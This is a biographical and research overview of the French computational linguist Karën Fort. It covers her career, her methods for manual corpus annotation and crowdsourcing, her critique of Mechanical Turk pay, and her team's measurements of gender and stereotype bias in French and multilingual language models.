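# Karën Fort: career, research and public views of a French computational linguist

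## Who is Karën Fort, and what has her career been?

Karën Fort is a French computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of programs to analyse or produce human language. She is a professor at the Université de Lorraine and does her research at LORIA, a computer science laboratory in Nancy. There she belongs to the Sémagramme team, which the university runs jointly with two national research bodies, Inria and the CNRS, according to Loria's *Karën Fort on ethics in natural language processing* (2024). She also heads the second year of the university's master's programme in NLP. She first studied the people who label texts by hand, and later extended her research to the ethics of NLP and the stereotypes that language programs reproduce.

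French researchers call the field TAL, for *traitement automatique des langues*. Language is awkward for a computer to process. In *Éthique et recherche en Traitement Automatique des Langues*, Fort (2017) gave an example from the linguist Benoît Habert. In speech, "mon beau-frère et ma sœur" (my brother-in-law and my sister) sounds the same as "mon beau-frère est masseur" (my brother-in-law is a masseur), so a program has to work out where each word begins and ends.

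A few other terms recur in her work. A corpus is a collection of texts or recordings that researchers study or use to train programs. In manual annotation, people add labels to a corpus, such as the part of speech of each word. Fort pointed out in the abstract of her doctoral thesis, which appears in Namer (2012), *Résumés de thèses*, that NLP researchers need these labels to build and evaluate their tools. Crowdsourcing means handing a task to a large, open group of people, paid or unpaid; Fort's French word for it is "myriadisation". A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, and so can score or write sentences. Fort has compared the text used to train a large one to 100 million copies of *Around the World in Eighty Days*.

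### Present duties

The master's programme belongs to the IDMC, the university's institute for digital sciences. The IDMC names Fort as the person responsible for the second year on its page for the *2nd year MSc in Natural Language Processing*. Students take courses taught in English on logic, statistics, linguistics and programming, then spend the second semester on a paid internship in a laboratory or a company. Maxime Amblard directs the whole programme and runs its first year.

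In *2nd year MSc in NLP*, her welcome slides for new students, Fort (2025) told a class of almost 50 that they had to find their own internships, that each subject needed her approval, and that she would reject any that was not NLP. Straight after a slide on plagiarism, she said of using a large language model for coursework, "It is like going to the gym with a forklift!" She teaches the ethics course, runs the software projects and shares a course on career orientation with H. de Mazancourt. In 2024–2025 all students took ethics as part of a common unit. A year later it was part of the robustness specialisation, one of two that the programme offered.

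Fort is also the local coordinator of Language and Communication Technologies, a master's programme that several European universities offer together under the Erasmus Mundus scheme. She leads InExtenso, a project on measuring bias in language models funded by the French National Research Agency. Since 2021 she has co-chaired the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society in the field. Fort's *Summer schools* lists courses she has taught outside Nancy. At a health-technology school in Wattwiller in 2026, her sessions ranged from the philosophical bases of ethics to biases and beyond. At Banyuls-sur-mer in 2022, she taught how to do, evaluate and crowdsource manual annotation.

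### From translation to a doctorate in computer science

Fort taught and studied languages before she moved into computing. According to the *CV* on Loria's website, she taught French full time at a pedagogical institute in Yoshkar-Ola, in the Mari Republic of Russia, in 1993–1994. She then took a postgraduate diploma in specialised translation and multilingual text production, with English and Russian, at the Université Stendhal in Grenoble, and finished first in her year in 1997. The diploma was a DESS, a vocational qualification that the master's degree has since replaced.

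After a year as a translator, she worked for 16 months as a computational linguist at GETA, a research group in Grenoble's computer science laboratory. During that time she began a second DESS, covering both computing and social sciences, at the Université Pierre Mendès-France, also in Grenoble. She completed it in 2000.

Fort then spent six years in industry. She joined a Xerox business at Meylan, outside Grenoble, that sold multilingual knowledge-management software. She started in quality assurance and then became the development engineer in charge of linguistic resources, the dictionaries and similar data that language software uses. In 2003 she moved to TEMIS, a nearby text-mining company, where she remained in charge of linguistic resources until 2006. She notes in her CV that the team was the same. By the time she started her doctorate, she had spent years producing and checking the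 kind of data that academic researchers often take as given, an unusual background for someone who now writes mainly about ethics.

Fort moved to Nancy in 2006 as an engineer at LORIA. One of the two teams she worked for, Calligramme, later became Sémagramme, her present team, though she has not been with it continuously. In 2008 she took an engineering post at INIST, the CNRS institute for scientific and technical information, also in Nancy, and did her doctorate while working there.

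Fort was enrolled at the Université Paris 13, in its computer science laboratory, LIPN. Adeline Nazarenko supervised her there, and Claire François of INIST co-supervised. Fort defended her thesis on 7 December 2012. Lori Lamel of the CNRS chaired the jury, and Habert was one of its two reviewers. In the thesis, Fort set out a method for organising manual annotation. She returned to the subject in a 2016 book.

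While working on her doctorate in the early 2010s, Fort came across microwork, a form of crowdsourcing in which people earn small sums for very short tasks. The way these workers were treated led her to write a paper about it. According to Loria, this was the start of her interest in ethics, the second of her two subjects.

### A post in Paris and a laboratory in Nancy

In French universities, someone with a new doctorate often starts as an ATER, a temporary lecturer on a fixed-term contract. Above that are two permanent ranks: *maître de conférences* (*maîtresse* for a woman), which English-language biographies usually translate as "associate professor", and *professeur des universités*, a full professor. Candidates for a professorship normally need the habilitation, or HDR, a qualification that researchers take some years after the doctorate and that also allows them to supervise doctoral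 students officially.

From 2012 to 2014, Fort was an ATER at the École des Mines de Nancy, an engineering school, and did her research with Sémagramme. In 2014 she became *maîtresse de conférences* in computer science at the Université Paris-Sorbonne, which merged into Sorbonne Université in 2018.

Her employer was now in Paris, but she kept her ties to LORIA, the laboratory in Nancy. Her formal affiliation was with STIH, a Sorbonne research unit. She gave that affiliation in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole* (Fort, Adda and Cohen, 2016), the introduction to a special issue of the French journal *TAL* on ethics, and it still appeared beside her name on the title page of a student's thesis in December 2020. Yet by October 2019 a CNRS directory of cognitive science, RISC (2014), listed her at "LORIA, Sorbonne Université", and a biography on the ACL's wiki, *User:Fortkare*,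 describes her as an associate professor at Sorbonne Université who does her research at LORIA. The two affiliations overlapped for a time, and it is hard to determine the exact year in which LORIA became her main laboratory again.

She also defended her habilitation at LORIA, on 23 November 2022, almost ten years after her doctorate. Her mentor was Claire Gardent, a CNRS research director, and the jury of eight included Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University in Milan and Massimo Poesio of Queen Mary University in London. The habilitation brought her two subjects together under the title *Myriadisation et éthique pour le traitement automatique des langues* (crowdsourcing and ethics for NLP). In the abstract, published in *Résumés de thèses et HDR* (Pogodalla, 2022), Fort said she joined them because deep learning had sharply increased the field's need for data and ethical questions had multiplied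 at the same time. She also called herself a forerunner in the ethics of NLP, which she said gained real recognition as a subfield only from 2016.

Fort's professorship in Nancy dates from 2024, most probably from September. *Teaching (FR)*, the teaching page of her website, lists her courses at the IDMC "from 2024". In her *2nd year MSc in NLP* slides, Fort (2024) presented herself as head of the second year when term opened on 2 September 2024, and by December Loria was introducing her as a professor. Such appointments usually take effect at the start of the academic year, and the Université de Lorraine's job notice for another computer science post gives a starting date of 1 September. These dates agree closely, but none of the sources is an official record of her appointment.

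Many sources still give her old title. The wiki biography and the CNRS directory entry describe her position before 2024, as do the affiliations on most of her papers from the Paris years. When sources disagree, it is nearly always because some are older than others.

### Collaborators

Most of Fort's publications have several authors, and a few of her co-authors recur over many years. Gilles Adda, of the CNRS laboratory LIMSI near Paris, and Kevin Bretonnel Cohen, of the University of Colorado School of Medicine, wrote the 2016 introduction on ethics with her. The three asked why a field that handles so much human language had given ethics less attention than other sciences had. Fort and Alain Couillault published a survey about ethics in NLP the same year.

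Fort works with Bruno Guillaume on annotation games and French language resources. He also teaches the course on lexical resources in her master's programme. *Hostomytho* (Hiebel, Remy, Guillaume and colleagues, 2024) describes one of their joint projects, a game in which players judge and annotate artificial medical texts.

Aurélie Névéol has become Fort's closest collaborator on bias. Névéol is a director of research at LISN, a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay. She also works on medical language, which explains why clinical texts appear so often in their joint papers. She is also credited on *Hostomytho*, so Fort's collaborators on games and on bias overlap.

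Fort also writes with people outside this group, often from other disciplines. Marc Anderson and Fort studied how acceptable ethical recommendations are in industry (*Evaluating the acceptability of ethical recommendations in industry 4.0*, 2024). Vincent P. Martin, Fort and Jean-Arthur Micoulaud-Franchi examined how lists of forbidden terms in the United States affect mental health research (*Latrumplang, instrument de destruction de la pensée*, 2025).

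### Doctoral students

Alice Millour is one of two doctoral students whose work represents the two halves of Fort's research. She defended her thesis, *Myriadisation de ressources linguistiques pour le traitement automatique de langues non standardisées* (Millour, 2020), at Sorbonne Université on 14 December 2020. It dealt with crowdsourcing as a way to obtain data for languages that have no settled standard form. Fort, who did not yet have her habilitation, directed the thesis jointly with Claude Montacié, a professor at the same university.

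Fanny Ducel began her doctorate at LISN in 2023, under Névéol and Fort. She studies stereotyped bias, a model's systematic tendency to link a social group with a stereotype about it. She examines autoregressive language models, which write text by predicting one word after another. In her June 2026 CV, Ducel wrote that she would defend her thesis in autumn 2026.

Ducel's training spanned both cities where Fort worked, Paris and Nancy. She studied at Sorbonne Université, where Fort taught, and did three spring or summer internships under Fort's supervision at LORIA, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first, at the end of her bachelor's degree, was about whether NLP papers name the languages they study, and it led to two conference papers. The second was about the claims NLP researchers make in their articles. The third, which also involved Névéol, became a master's thesis on bias. The thesis won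 a French prize for applied linguistics and grew into her doctorate.

Since then Ducel has taught in Nancy, including sessions of Fort's courses on ethics and software projects, and has helped supervise master's students there. Two of them, Loïc Leclere and Arthur Pedrini, worked on detecting racist bias in models using prompts that switch between languages. They co-wrote a paper with Ducel, Névéol and Fort for the May 2026 edition of LREC, an international conference on language resources.

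## What did she contribute to annotation and crowdsourcing?

Very few NLP projects had published how they organised the hand-labelling of their corpora, and Fort's doctorate dealt with this gap. The field depends on these corpora, and mistakes in the labels affect both the programs and their test scores. Labelling was also expensive. In the slides for her thesis defence, *Les ressources annotées, un enjeu pour l'analyse de contenu*, Fort (2012) cited the Prague Dependency Treebank, a Czech corpus with grammatical labels, which took 22 people five years and cost $600,000.

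She based the thesis on campaigns she had taken part in or managed at INIST, on subjects including microbiology, football and pharmaceutical patents. Her starting point was that annotation is interpretation, so there is no absolute truth to check it against. *Manual Annotation*, her summer-school course (Fort, 2022), gives an example from football. A match commentary reports that Van Bommel, Bayern Munich's captain, is not even among the substitutes. Annotators told to mark players might well mark him, but they should leave him out because the campaign's labels were for producing match summaries.

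In her method, much of the work comes before the main labelling. A manager takes a sample of the corpus and drafts a guide, several annotators label the sample separately, and an expert settles their disagreements. This gives the manager a small reference corpus for measuring quality and estimating the task's difficulty. The manager keeps revising the guide throughout the campaign.

Fort still teaches annotation, with newer examples. In *Manual Annotation in NLP*, she quoted a 2025 master's thesis by Summer Devlin, who inspected a sample of language models' apparent errors on tweets about Catalan independence. About 60% of them came from wrong labels or irrelevant tweets.

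### A grid for measuring difficulty

In *Modeling the Complexity of Manual Annotation Tasks* (2012), Fort, Nazarenko and Rosset divided the complexity of a task into six dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. Two concern finding what to label, three concern choosing the label, and the sixth, context, affects both. They left out the amount of text and the number of annotators, which change the cost of a campaign but not its complexity.

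In one example, annotators searched abstracts of biology articles for genes that had been renamed. Fort and colleagues split this into two elementary tasks: finding the gene names, then deciding for each pair of names in an abstract whether one had replaced the other.

| Dimension | What it measures | Finding gene names | Linking old and new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How rare the items to label are among all the candidates | 0.9 | 0.95 |
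| Delimitation | How often annotators must correct where an item begins or ends | 0 | 0 |
| Expressiveness | Whether labels apply to single items, to relations or to other labels | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tagset dimension | How many labels there are to choose from | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguity | How many annotations the annotators marked as uncertain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Context | How much surrounding text and outside knowledge they need | 1 | 1 |

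Most of the scores come from simple formulas. Discrimination is 1 minus the share of candidates that need a label. The tagset score is the annotator's degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of labels, divided by 50 and capped at 1. Three labels give 2/50, or 0.04. Context has no formula; the analyst rates it on a five-step scale.

The profile can help organisers decide where to spend money. Gene renaming is hard to annotate because the relevant items are rare and annotators have to read a lot of the surrounding text, so Fort and colleagues recommended pre-annotation and easy access to the context. Deciding whether an English "it" refers to something or is impersonal, as in "it is raining", has a different profile. If a program has already marked the pronouns, discrimination is 0, but every case is ambiguous, so the money is better spent on a careful guide. In the real gene campaign,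 the annotators sometimes needed the full articles, but their tool had been set up only for abstracts.

The scores are less exact than they look. In a campaign to annotate names in French broadcasts, the ambiguity score for one set of labels was 0.12 on a small sample and 0.49 on the whole corpus. The tagset score for another set in the same campaign was 0.2 in the paper and 0.34 in Fort's defence slides that month, because the degrees of freedom were counted differently. Fort and colleagues validated the grid on past campaigns, where it fitted the known difficulties, but did not use it to predict the cost of a new one.

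### Correcting a program's labels

In pre-annotation, a program labels the text first and people correct it. This should save time, but people may accept mistakes that they would not have made themselves. Fort and Benoît Sagot measured both effects in part-of-speech tagging in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010).

They trained a tagger, a program that assigns parts of speech, on eight different amounts of text from the Penn Treebank, a large English corpus. The amounts ranged from 10 sentences to almost 38,000. The eight resulting versions of the tagger were between 66.5% and 96.4% accurate. Two annotators then labelled other sentences from the corpus, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the output of one of the eight versions. Neither was a native speaker of English, and only one had experience of the task. They worked in a basic text editor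 and had 36 tags to remember.

The experienced annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to annotate ten sentences from scratch, and the other needed about 11.5. Both needed about 2.5 minutes when they corrected the best tagger's output. They were significantly slower only with the worst version. A tagger trained on just 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved about as much time as the best one. Fort and Sagot suggested that annotators have to read every sentence anyway, and that reading takes up most of the time once errors are fairly rare. If so, a team working on a language with no tagger could label 50 sentences by hand, train a rough tagger on them and use it to speed up the rest.

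The change in quality depended on the annotator. Measured against the Penn Treebank's own labels, the less experienced annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best tagger, while the experienced annotator's barely changed. With the 81.6% accurate tagger, the experienced annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. Some of these errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed lapses in concentration. The same annotator also repeated one of the best tagger's regular mistakes, labelling past participles as adjectives.

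These accuracy figures come from two annotators working on 25 sentences at a time, all of which they had already labelled from scratch. The experienced annotator's drop in accuracy amounts to about a dozen words. However, the figures are consistent with a study of an Alsatian dialect, *Pre-annotation Matters*, in which Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that annotators adjusted their effort to how good they thought the pre-annotation was.

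### Measuring agreement

Since there is no absolute truth to compare labels with, researchers usually measure inter-annotator agreement, which shows whether people label consistently. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

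Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they used them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items. If each uses two labels equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each uses one label 90% of the time, expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The annotators still disagree on 10 items, but each disagreement lowers kappa much more because expected agreement is higher. On one common scale, which Fort showed at her defence, 0.80 is the threshold for good agreement and anything below 0.67 should be ignored.

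This effect, called prevalence, matters because many tasks involve rare labels. In the gene renaming campaign, two annotators gave the same answer for 18,980 of 19,054 pairs, or 99.6%, but both had left nearly all of these pairs unmarked. Of the 214 pairs that at least one of them had marked, they agreed on 140. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.8, and Fort concluded that such a correction was indispensable when one label dominates. She also recommended looking at the full table of the annotators' choices, which shows where they disagreed.

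Kappa is also hard to calculate when annotators label phrases of varying length, as in the football commentaries, because it depends on how many items they could have labelled, and there is no obvious count. Fort and several colleagues therefore built a tool called Richter, which adds controlled amounts of error to a reference annotation and shows how each measure of agreement changes.

### The critique of Mechanical Turk

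By 2010, many NLP researchers were getting their labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where they could offer workers a few cents per task. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) objected to the practice in *Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?* They found 86 papers in the ACL's online archive that had used the site. Sagot, Fort and colleagues (2011) also published a critique in French, *Un turc mécanique pour les ressources linguistiques*.

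Fort and colleagues objected mainly to the pay, which averaged less than $2 an hour, and $1.25 in one survey. In the surveys they cited, 20% of workers called the site their primary source of income and another 50% a secondary one, although researchers often assumed that the workers were students or parents at home who were passing the time. The 20% did more than a third of all the tasks, and Fort and colleagues argued that for them, at least, this was work rather than a pastime.

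Fort and colleagues also doubted that the crowd was large. Over 500,000 people had registered, but Amazon published little about how many were active. A survey of 1,000 workers suggested that together they did between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week. An independent tracker counted 700,000 tasks a week on the whole site, and its creator advised multiplying by 8.5 to allow for tasks it missed and tasks that several people did. Dividing that adjusted total by the average number of tasks per surveyed worker gives between 15,059 and 42,912 active workers, of whom perhaps 3,000 to 8,600 did 80% of the work. The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier, which they called conjectural, but even a large error would leave the total far below 500,000.

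Fort and her colleagues reported mixed evidence on the quality of crowdsourced work. Workers' transcriptions and translations were good enough to train programs, but on harder tasks, such as choosing between nine or ten senses of a word, a few trained annotators did better than many untrained workers. They also thought the market drove good workers away, because requesters could not easily tell careful workers from cheats and so kept pay low.

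Mechanical Turk workers could not bargain collectively and had no real means of redress or guarantee of payment, even for work done properly. Fort and colleagues feared that funders would come to treat Mechanical Turk prices as normal, so that projects paying ordinary wages would struggle to get grants. As alternatives, they proposed partly automatic annotation, better tools, games with a purpose, and microwork sites with guaranteed minimum pay. They also wanted funders to require ethical review of crowdsourced experiments. Fort soon began helping to draft the Ethics and Big Data Charter.

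There is also a good case for microwork, which can cost a tenth of the usual price or less. In *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk*, researchers had workers code passages of text for features such as emotional tone. The job cost $19 and took 17.5 days, and the researchers judged the results reliable and accurate. Low pay also does not necessarily mean careless work. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected how satisfied workers were and whether they dropped out, but not how well they did the tasks. It still concluded that very low pay is unethical.

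Later evidence supports Fort and colleagues most strongly on pay. In *A data-driven analysis of workers' earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Adams, Hara and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work. Fort and colleagues' objection about quality holds only for some tasks.

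In 2016, Cohen, Fort and others varied the pay for language tasks on the site to test whether paying more per task would raise workers' hourly earnings. Hourly earnings stayed roughly the same, because workers spent longer on the tasks that paid more. A requester who wants to pay fairly therefore has to consider the hourly rate and cannot rely on raising the price of each task.

### ZombiLingo

Games avoid the question of wages, since people play for fun. Fort and Bruno Guillaume built one called ZombiLingo for annotating dependency syntax, which describes a sentence as a set of links between each word and the word it depends on. In "the cat sleeps", "cat" depends on "sleeps" as its subject. The task looked too hard for untrained volunteers, and French schools do not teach this kind of analysis. Fort, Guillaume and Chastant described the game's design, and a prototype came out in July 2014.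 Guillaume, Fort and Lefebvre reported the results in *Crowdsourcing Complex Language Resources* (2016).

Players choose one type of link, such as the subject, and answer ten questions about it rather than analysing whole sentences. In each question, the game highlights a word and the player clicks on the word linked to it. Harder links become available at higher levels. Players earn points, in the form of brains, when their answer matches one from another player or from a parser, a program that analyses syntax.

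Before playing with a new type of link, players must train on sentences from an expert-checked corpus, and the game shows the right answer after each mistake. The game adds more of these sentences during normal play as a check, and players who fail too many must repeat the training. To avoid wasting players' time on easy cases, the team ran two parsers over each text and asked players only about the links on which the parsers disagreed.

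By July 2016, 647 registered players had produced 107,719 annotations on a corpus of 5,221 sentences. To test the annotations' quality, Guillaume and colleagues put 776 expert-annotated sentences into the game as if they were new. In the results below, precision is the share of proposed links that were right, recall is the share of correct links that were found, and the F-measure combines the two.

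| | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talismane (parser) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.752 |
| FRDEP-PARSE (parser) | 0.852 | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| ZombiLingo | 0.932 | 0.674 | 0.782 |

The game's links were correct much more often than the parsers' links, but there were fewer of them, and overall the game scored slightly below the better parser. This was because play was uneven. Players answered 4.65 questions per available item on tense auxiliaries but only 0.04 on modifiers, which are very common. The game scored higher than both parsers on every type of link that had more than one answer per item. Volunteers can therefore learn a difficult annotation task, if enough of them play every part of it.

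Finding those players was the hardest part. They came in waves after public events and competitions, and the team had to keep advertising. The design also had weaknesses. Players rarely used the button for questions with no right answer, and the game had no questions about the 2.5% of links on which both parsers made the same mistake. Games are also expensive to design.

Fort still continued to work with volunteers. *Towards (more) complex corpora annotation using a game with a purpose* (2017) tested players on scientific texts about DNA. Another game, RigorMortis, deals with multiword expressions, which are groups of words that form a unit. Volunteers also wrote stereotypes for the French version of CrowS-Pairs, a dataset for measuring bias in language models.

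### The 2016 book

*Collaborative Annotation for Reliable Natural Language Processing* combines Fort's work on organising annotation with her work on crowdsourcing. She argued that NLP had come to depend on hand-labelled corpora, but that researchers still paid little attention to how people made them. She proposed "annotation engineering", a precisely defined process that covers the annotation guide, the people, the tools and the measurement of quality.

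She applied the same standards to crowdsourcing and disputed the common view that it relies on a large crowd of non-experts. A small number of participants usually do most of the work, and with training and practice they become experts in the task, even if they know no linguistics.

Fort also teaches that this trouble is worth taking because corpora stay in use longer than programs. Researchers were still using the Penn Treebank in 2022, some thirty years after its creation and long after the tagger that produced its first draft of labels had fallen out of use. She tells students not to let their annotation depend on current tools.

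## What have her studies found about bias in language models?

Fort's research on bias also began with a hand-made corpus, a set of French sentences that she and Aurélie Névéol started collecting in 2021 to test language models for stereotyped bias. Later, with Fanny Ducel, they studied the texts that models generate. They found bias in most of the models they tested, though the amount varied greatly between models.

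Ducel, Névéol and Fort also reviewed existing research on bias and found that it is itself skewed. Fort (2023) similarly wrote in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic evaluation of biases in large language models* that most studies dealt with English, North American society and one older type of model. That text is the summary of her project InExtenso, which began in September 2023 and runs for 48 months on a grant of €581,601. Its partners are LORIA, Névéol's laboratory LISN and the university hospital in Rouen.

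The project's full title refers to two ways of measuring bias. Intrinsic measures look at the probabilities inside a model, and extrinsic measures look at what the model produces when people use it. Researchers do not know how far bias in a model's probabilities leads to bias in its output, so the project examines both in models used for two medical tasks. These are helping to diagnose mental illness and extracting information from clinical records, for example to find patients for a trial.

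### French CrowS-Pairs

In *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) adapted an American dataset of sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ only in the group they name. The French version has 1,467 translated pairs and, according to the paper's published abstract, 212 new ones based on stereotypes that volunteers submitted online.

One pair is "Les femmes parlent à tort et à travers" (women talk without thinking) and the same sentence about "les hommes" (men). The study tested masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The test hides each word the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives those words, first with "femmes" in the sentence and then with "hommes". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence, here the one about women, gets the higher total, so 50 means no preference.

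The method works only if the two sentences are otherwise identical, which is hard to achieve in French. "Les femmes sont bavardes" (women are talkative) would be a more natural translation, but the adjective becomes "bavards" for men, so two words would change.

These were the scores in 2022:

| Model | All pairs | Translated pairs | New French pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT | 59.3 | 59.9 | 56.1 |
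| FrALBERT | 55.9 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| FlauBERT | 53.7 | 54.4 | 47.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | 50.9 | 50.2 | 57.1 |

The first three models, which were built for French, had overall scores significantly above 50, but multilingual BERT did not. The English models BERT and RoBERTa scored 61.3 and 65.1 on the English version of the same material.

Multilingual BERT looks neutral overall, but it had the highest score of the four models on the new French pairs. This could mean that translated American stereotypes miss some of its bias. But with about 210 pairs, chance alone can move a score by almost 7 points, and FlauBERT scored lower on the new pairs than it did overall. Scores for single types of bias are also uncertain. For example, FrALBERT's scores of 81.3 on sexual orientation and 38.9 on age each come from about 90 pairs.

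The volunteers' answers showed how hard it is to define a stereotype. Névéol and colleagues asked 52 people which type of bias, if any, each translated sentence expressed. Inter-annotator agreement was only 0.41, and in 18% of cases the volunteers saw no relevant bias. A sentence about Marie shrieking at a spider may draw on a stereotype about women or just describe Marie. Névéol and colleagues therefore count only a consistent preference over many pairs as evidence of bias.

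### Flaws in the original pairs

In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four datasets for measuring bias, including the original CrowS-Pairs, and found that many of its items were flawed. If a pair is badly made, a model may prefer one sentence for reasons unrelated to the stereotype.

Névéol and colleagues found the same problems while translating. In 22 pairs, the sentences also differed in irrelevant wording, such as "pretending" in one and "acting" in the other. In 64 pairs, a second change altered the meaning, as in "Women always get into situations" and "Men don't always get into situations". Another 64 pairs compared groups of different kinds, such as "poor" and "white". The team corrected these pairs in French and published a corrected English version. It also dropped 41 pairs that were untranslatable or too closely tied to American culture.

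The English models' scores barely changed after the corrections, so these flaws had not produced the earlier findings of bias. The corrections do not show whether a model's preference between two sentences predicts what it will do in practice. Névéol and colleagues cited research in which another internal measure of bias did not correlate with bias in applications. They also warned that the dataset is useless for testing any model trained on it.

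### Comparing cultures

In *Your Stereotypical Mileage May Vary* (2024), Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues extended the French dataset to seven more languages, adding 11,139 sentence pairs. In every language, the models favoured the stereotyped sentences for most types of bias. But the researchers concluded that the scores were hard to compare across languages and cultures.

In the earlier French translation, the translators sometimes had to change a stereotype to keep a sentence plausible, so Mexicans who love to cook tacos became Moroccans who love to make couscous. Other stereotypes can be translated unchanged but are weaker or absent in France. Névéol and colleagues thought the idea that women love to shop for shoes was weaker in France than in the United States, and the stereotype about police officers and doughnuts does not exist in France. A French model with a low score on such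 pairs may be less biased, or its training text may contain the stereotype less often. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models in one language than for ranking languages.

### Cover letters

French often reveals the writer's gender. A woman applying for a job says she is "motivée", and a man says he is "motivé". *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs* (Ducel, Névéol and Fort, 2024) used this to measure bias in cover letters.

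The researchers had the models write job application letters from openings that did not show the applicant's gender, such as "I have a diploma in ___ and I am looking for a job". They filled the blank with one of 203 fields of work in French, or 55 in Italian. A program then found the words that agreed in gender with the letter's "I" and labelled the letter masculine or feminine, depending on which gender was more frequent among those words. It gave the right label to 92.8% of 600 French letters that one of the researchers had checked by hand.

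The models generated more than 52,000 French letters, about half of them from these neutral openings. In that half, 42.1% of the letters were masculine and 20.1% feminine, a ratio of about two to one. Most of the others had no gender markers. In Italian, 50% of 2,505 letters were masculine and 6.1% feminine, about eight to one. The journal version, *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (2024), increased the number of Italian letters to over 4,100 and reported the same ratios.

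The study covered seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In French, XGLM, a multilingual model, wrote almost as many feminine letters as masculine ones, while Vigogne, a French adaptation of Meta's LLaMA, wrote over 74% in the masculine and 4.8% in the feminine. Only two models wrote in Italian, with ratios of about three to one and thirteen to one, so the average of eight to one depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

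French grammar may also explain part of the result, because it uses the masculine by default when a person's gender is unknown. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) treats this use of the masculine as a bias in its own right. But the default cannot explain why letters for hairdressing, childcare and medical secretarial work were mostly feminine, while those for masonry, electronics and driving construction machinery were strongly masculine.

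In the other half of the French letters, the opening gave the applicant's gender, but the rest of the letter did not always match it. After a feminine opening, 18% of letters were mainly masculine or had an even mix of gender markers, and the share was 52% for women applying to drive construction machinery. After a masculine opening, 10% were mainly feminine or mixed. Openings with the inclusive spelling "diplômé·e", which covers both genders, led to 36.8% masculine letters and 14.7% feminine ones.

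### The MascuLead leaderboard

In *Introducing MascuLead*, Ducel, André and colleagues (2025) turned the cover-letter test into a public ranking. Developers often choose models from leaderboards that measure knowledge or reasoning, and the researchers wanted them to consider bias as well. The team added 74,490 letters from eight more models, bringing the total to 14 models.

The new models came in pairs of a base model, which continues a text, and a version trained further to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. The table gives the gender gap (the percentage of masculine letters minus the percentage of feminine ones) for neutral openings.

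| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.05 | 65.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 23.70 | 57.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 47.67 |
| CroissantLLM | −8.15 | 23.89 |

The instruction-tuned version had the larger gap in every pair. Mistral's base version looks almost perfectly balanced, but about 40% of its letters were in English, which rarely marks the writer's gender, and others were gibberish. Part of Mistral's increase after tuning may therefore come from writing better French. Language cannot explain Gemma's increase, because both of its versions wrote almost entirely in French.

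The overall ranking is less reliable than these gaps. It also includes a score for ignoring the gender in the prompt, which is 32.79 for XGLM, although the earlier study reported only 4% for the same model. Ducel and colleagues also had doubts about leaderboards, which combine different qualities into one number and show no examples of a model's mistakes.

### Clinical cases

Hospitals cannot freely share patient records, so researchers have begun using language models to write artificial ones. In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) tested whether these artificial cases describe men and women fairly. They further trained seven open models on 2,048 real French cases, 51% of them about men and 48% about women. The models then wrote 21,000 cases on ten disorders from lists of symptoms and other details. A third of the prompts described a man, a third a woman,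 and a third gave no gender.

When the prompt gave no gender, the models wrote 1.9 times as many cases about men as about women. The balanced training material had not removed the imbalance. For six of the disorders, the number of men for each woman compares with real patients as follows:

| Disorder | Real patients | Generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 0.9 | 6.5 |
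| Bladder cancer | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| COVID-19 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Colon cancer | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Depression | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Most of the generated patients with depression were men, although depression is more common in women. Heart attack had the most extreme ratio of men to women, slightly above prostate cancer. Doctors already tend to miss heart disease in women, and Ducel and colleagues warned that students who learn from such cases could do the same.

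It is less obvious what the models should have written. An equal number of men and women would make no sense for prostate cancer. Matching the real figures would also cause problems, because they partly reflect past misdiagnosis. If doctors overlook heart attacks in women, the statistics will understate how many women have them. The NLP researchers Romane Gallienne and Thierry Poibeau have asked more generally who decides what a debiased model should produce. Any measure of bias depends on an answer, and for the cover letters, Ducel, Névéol and Fort assumed that a fair model would avoid gender markers or use both genders equally often.

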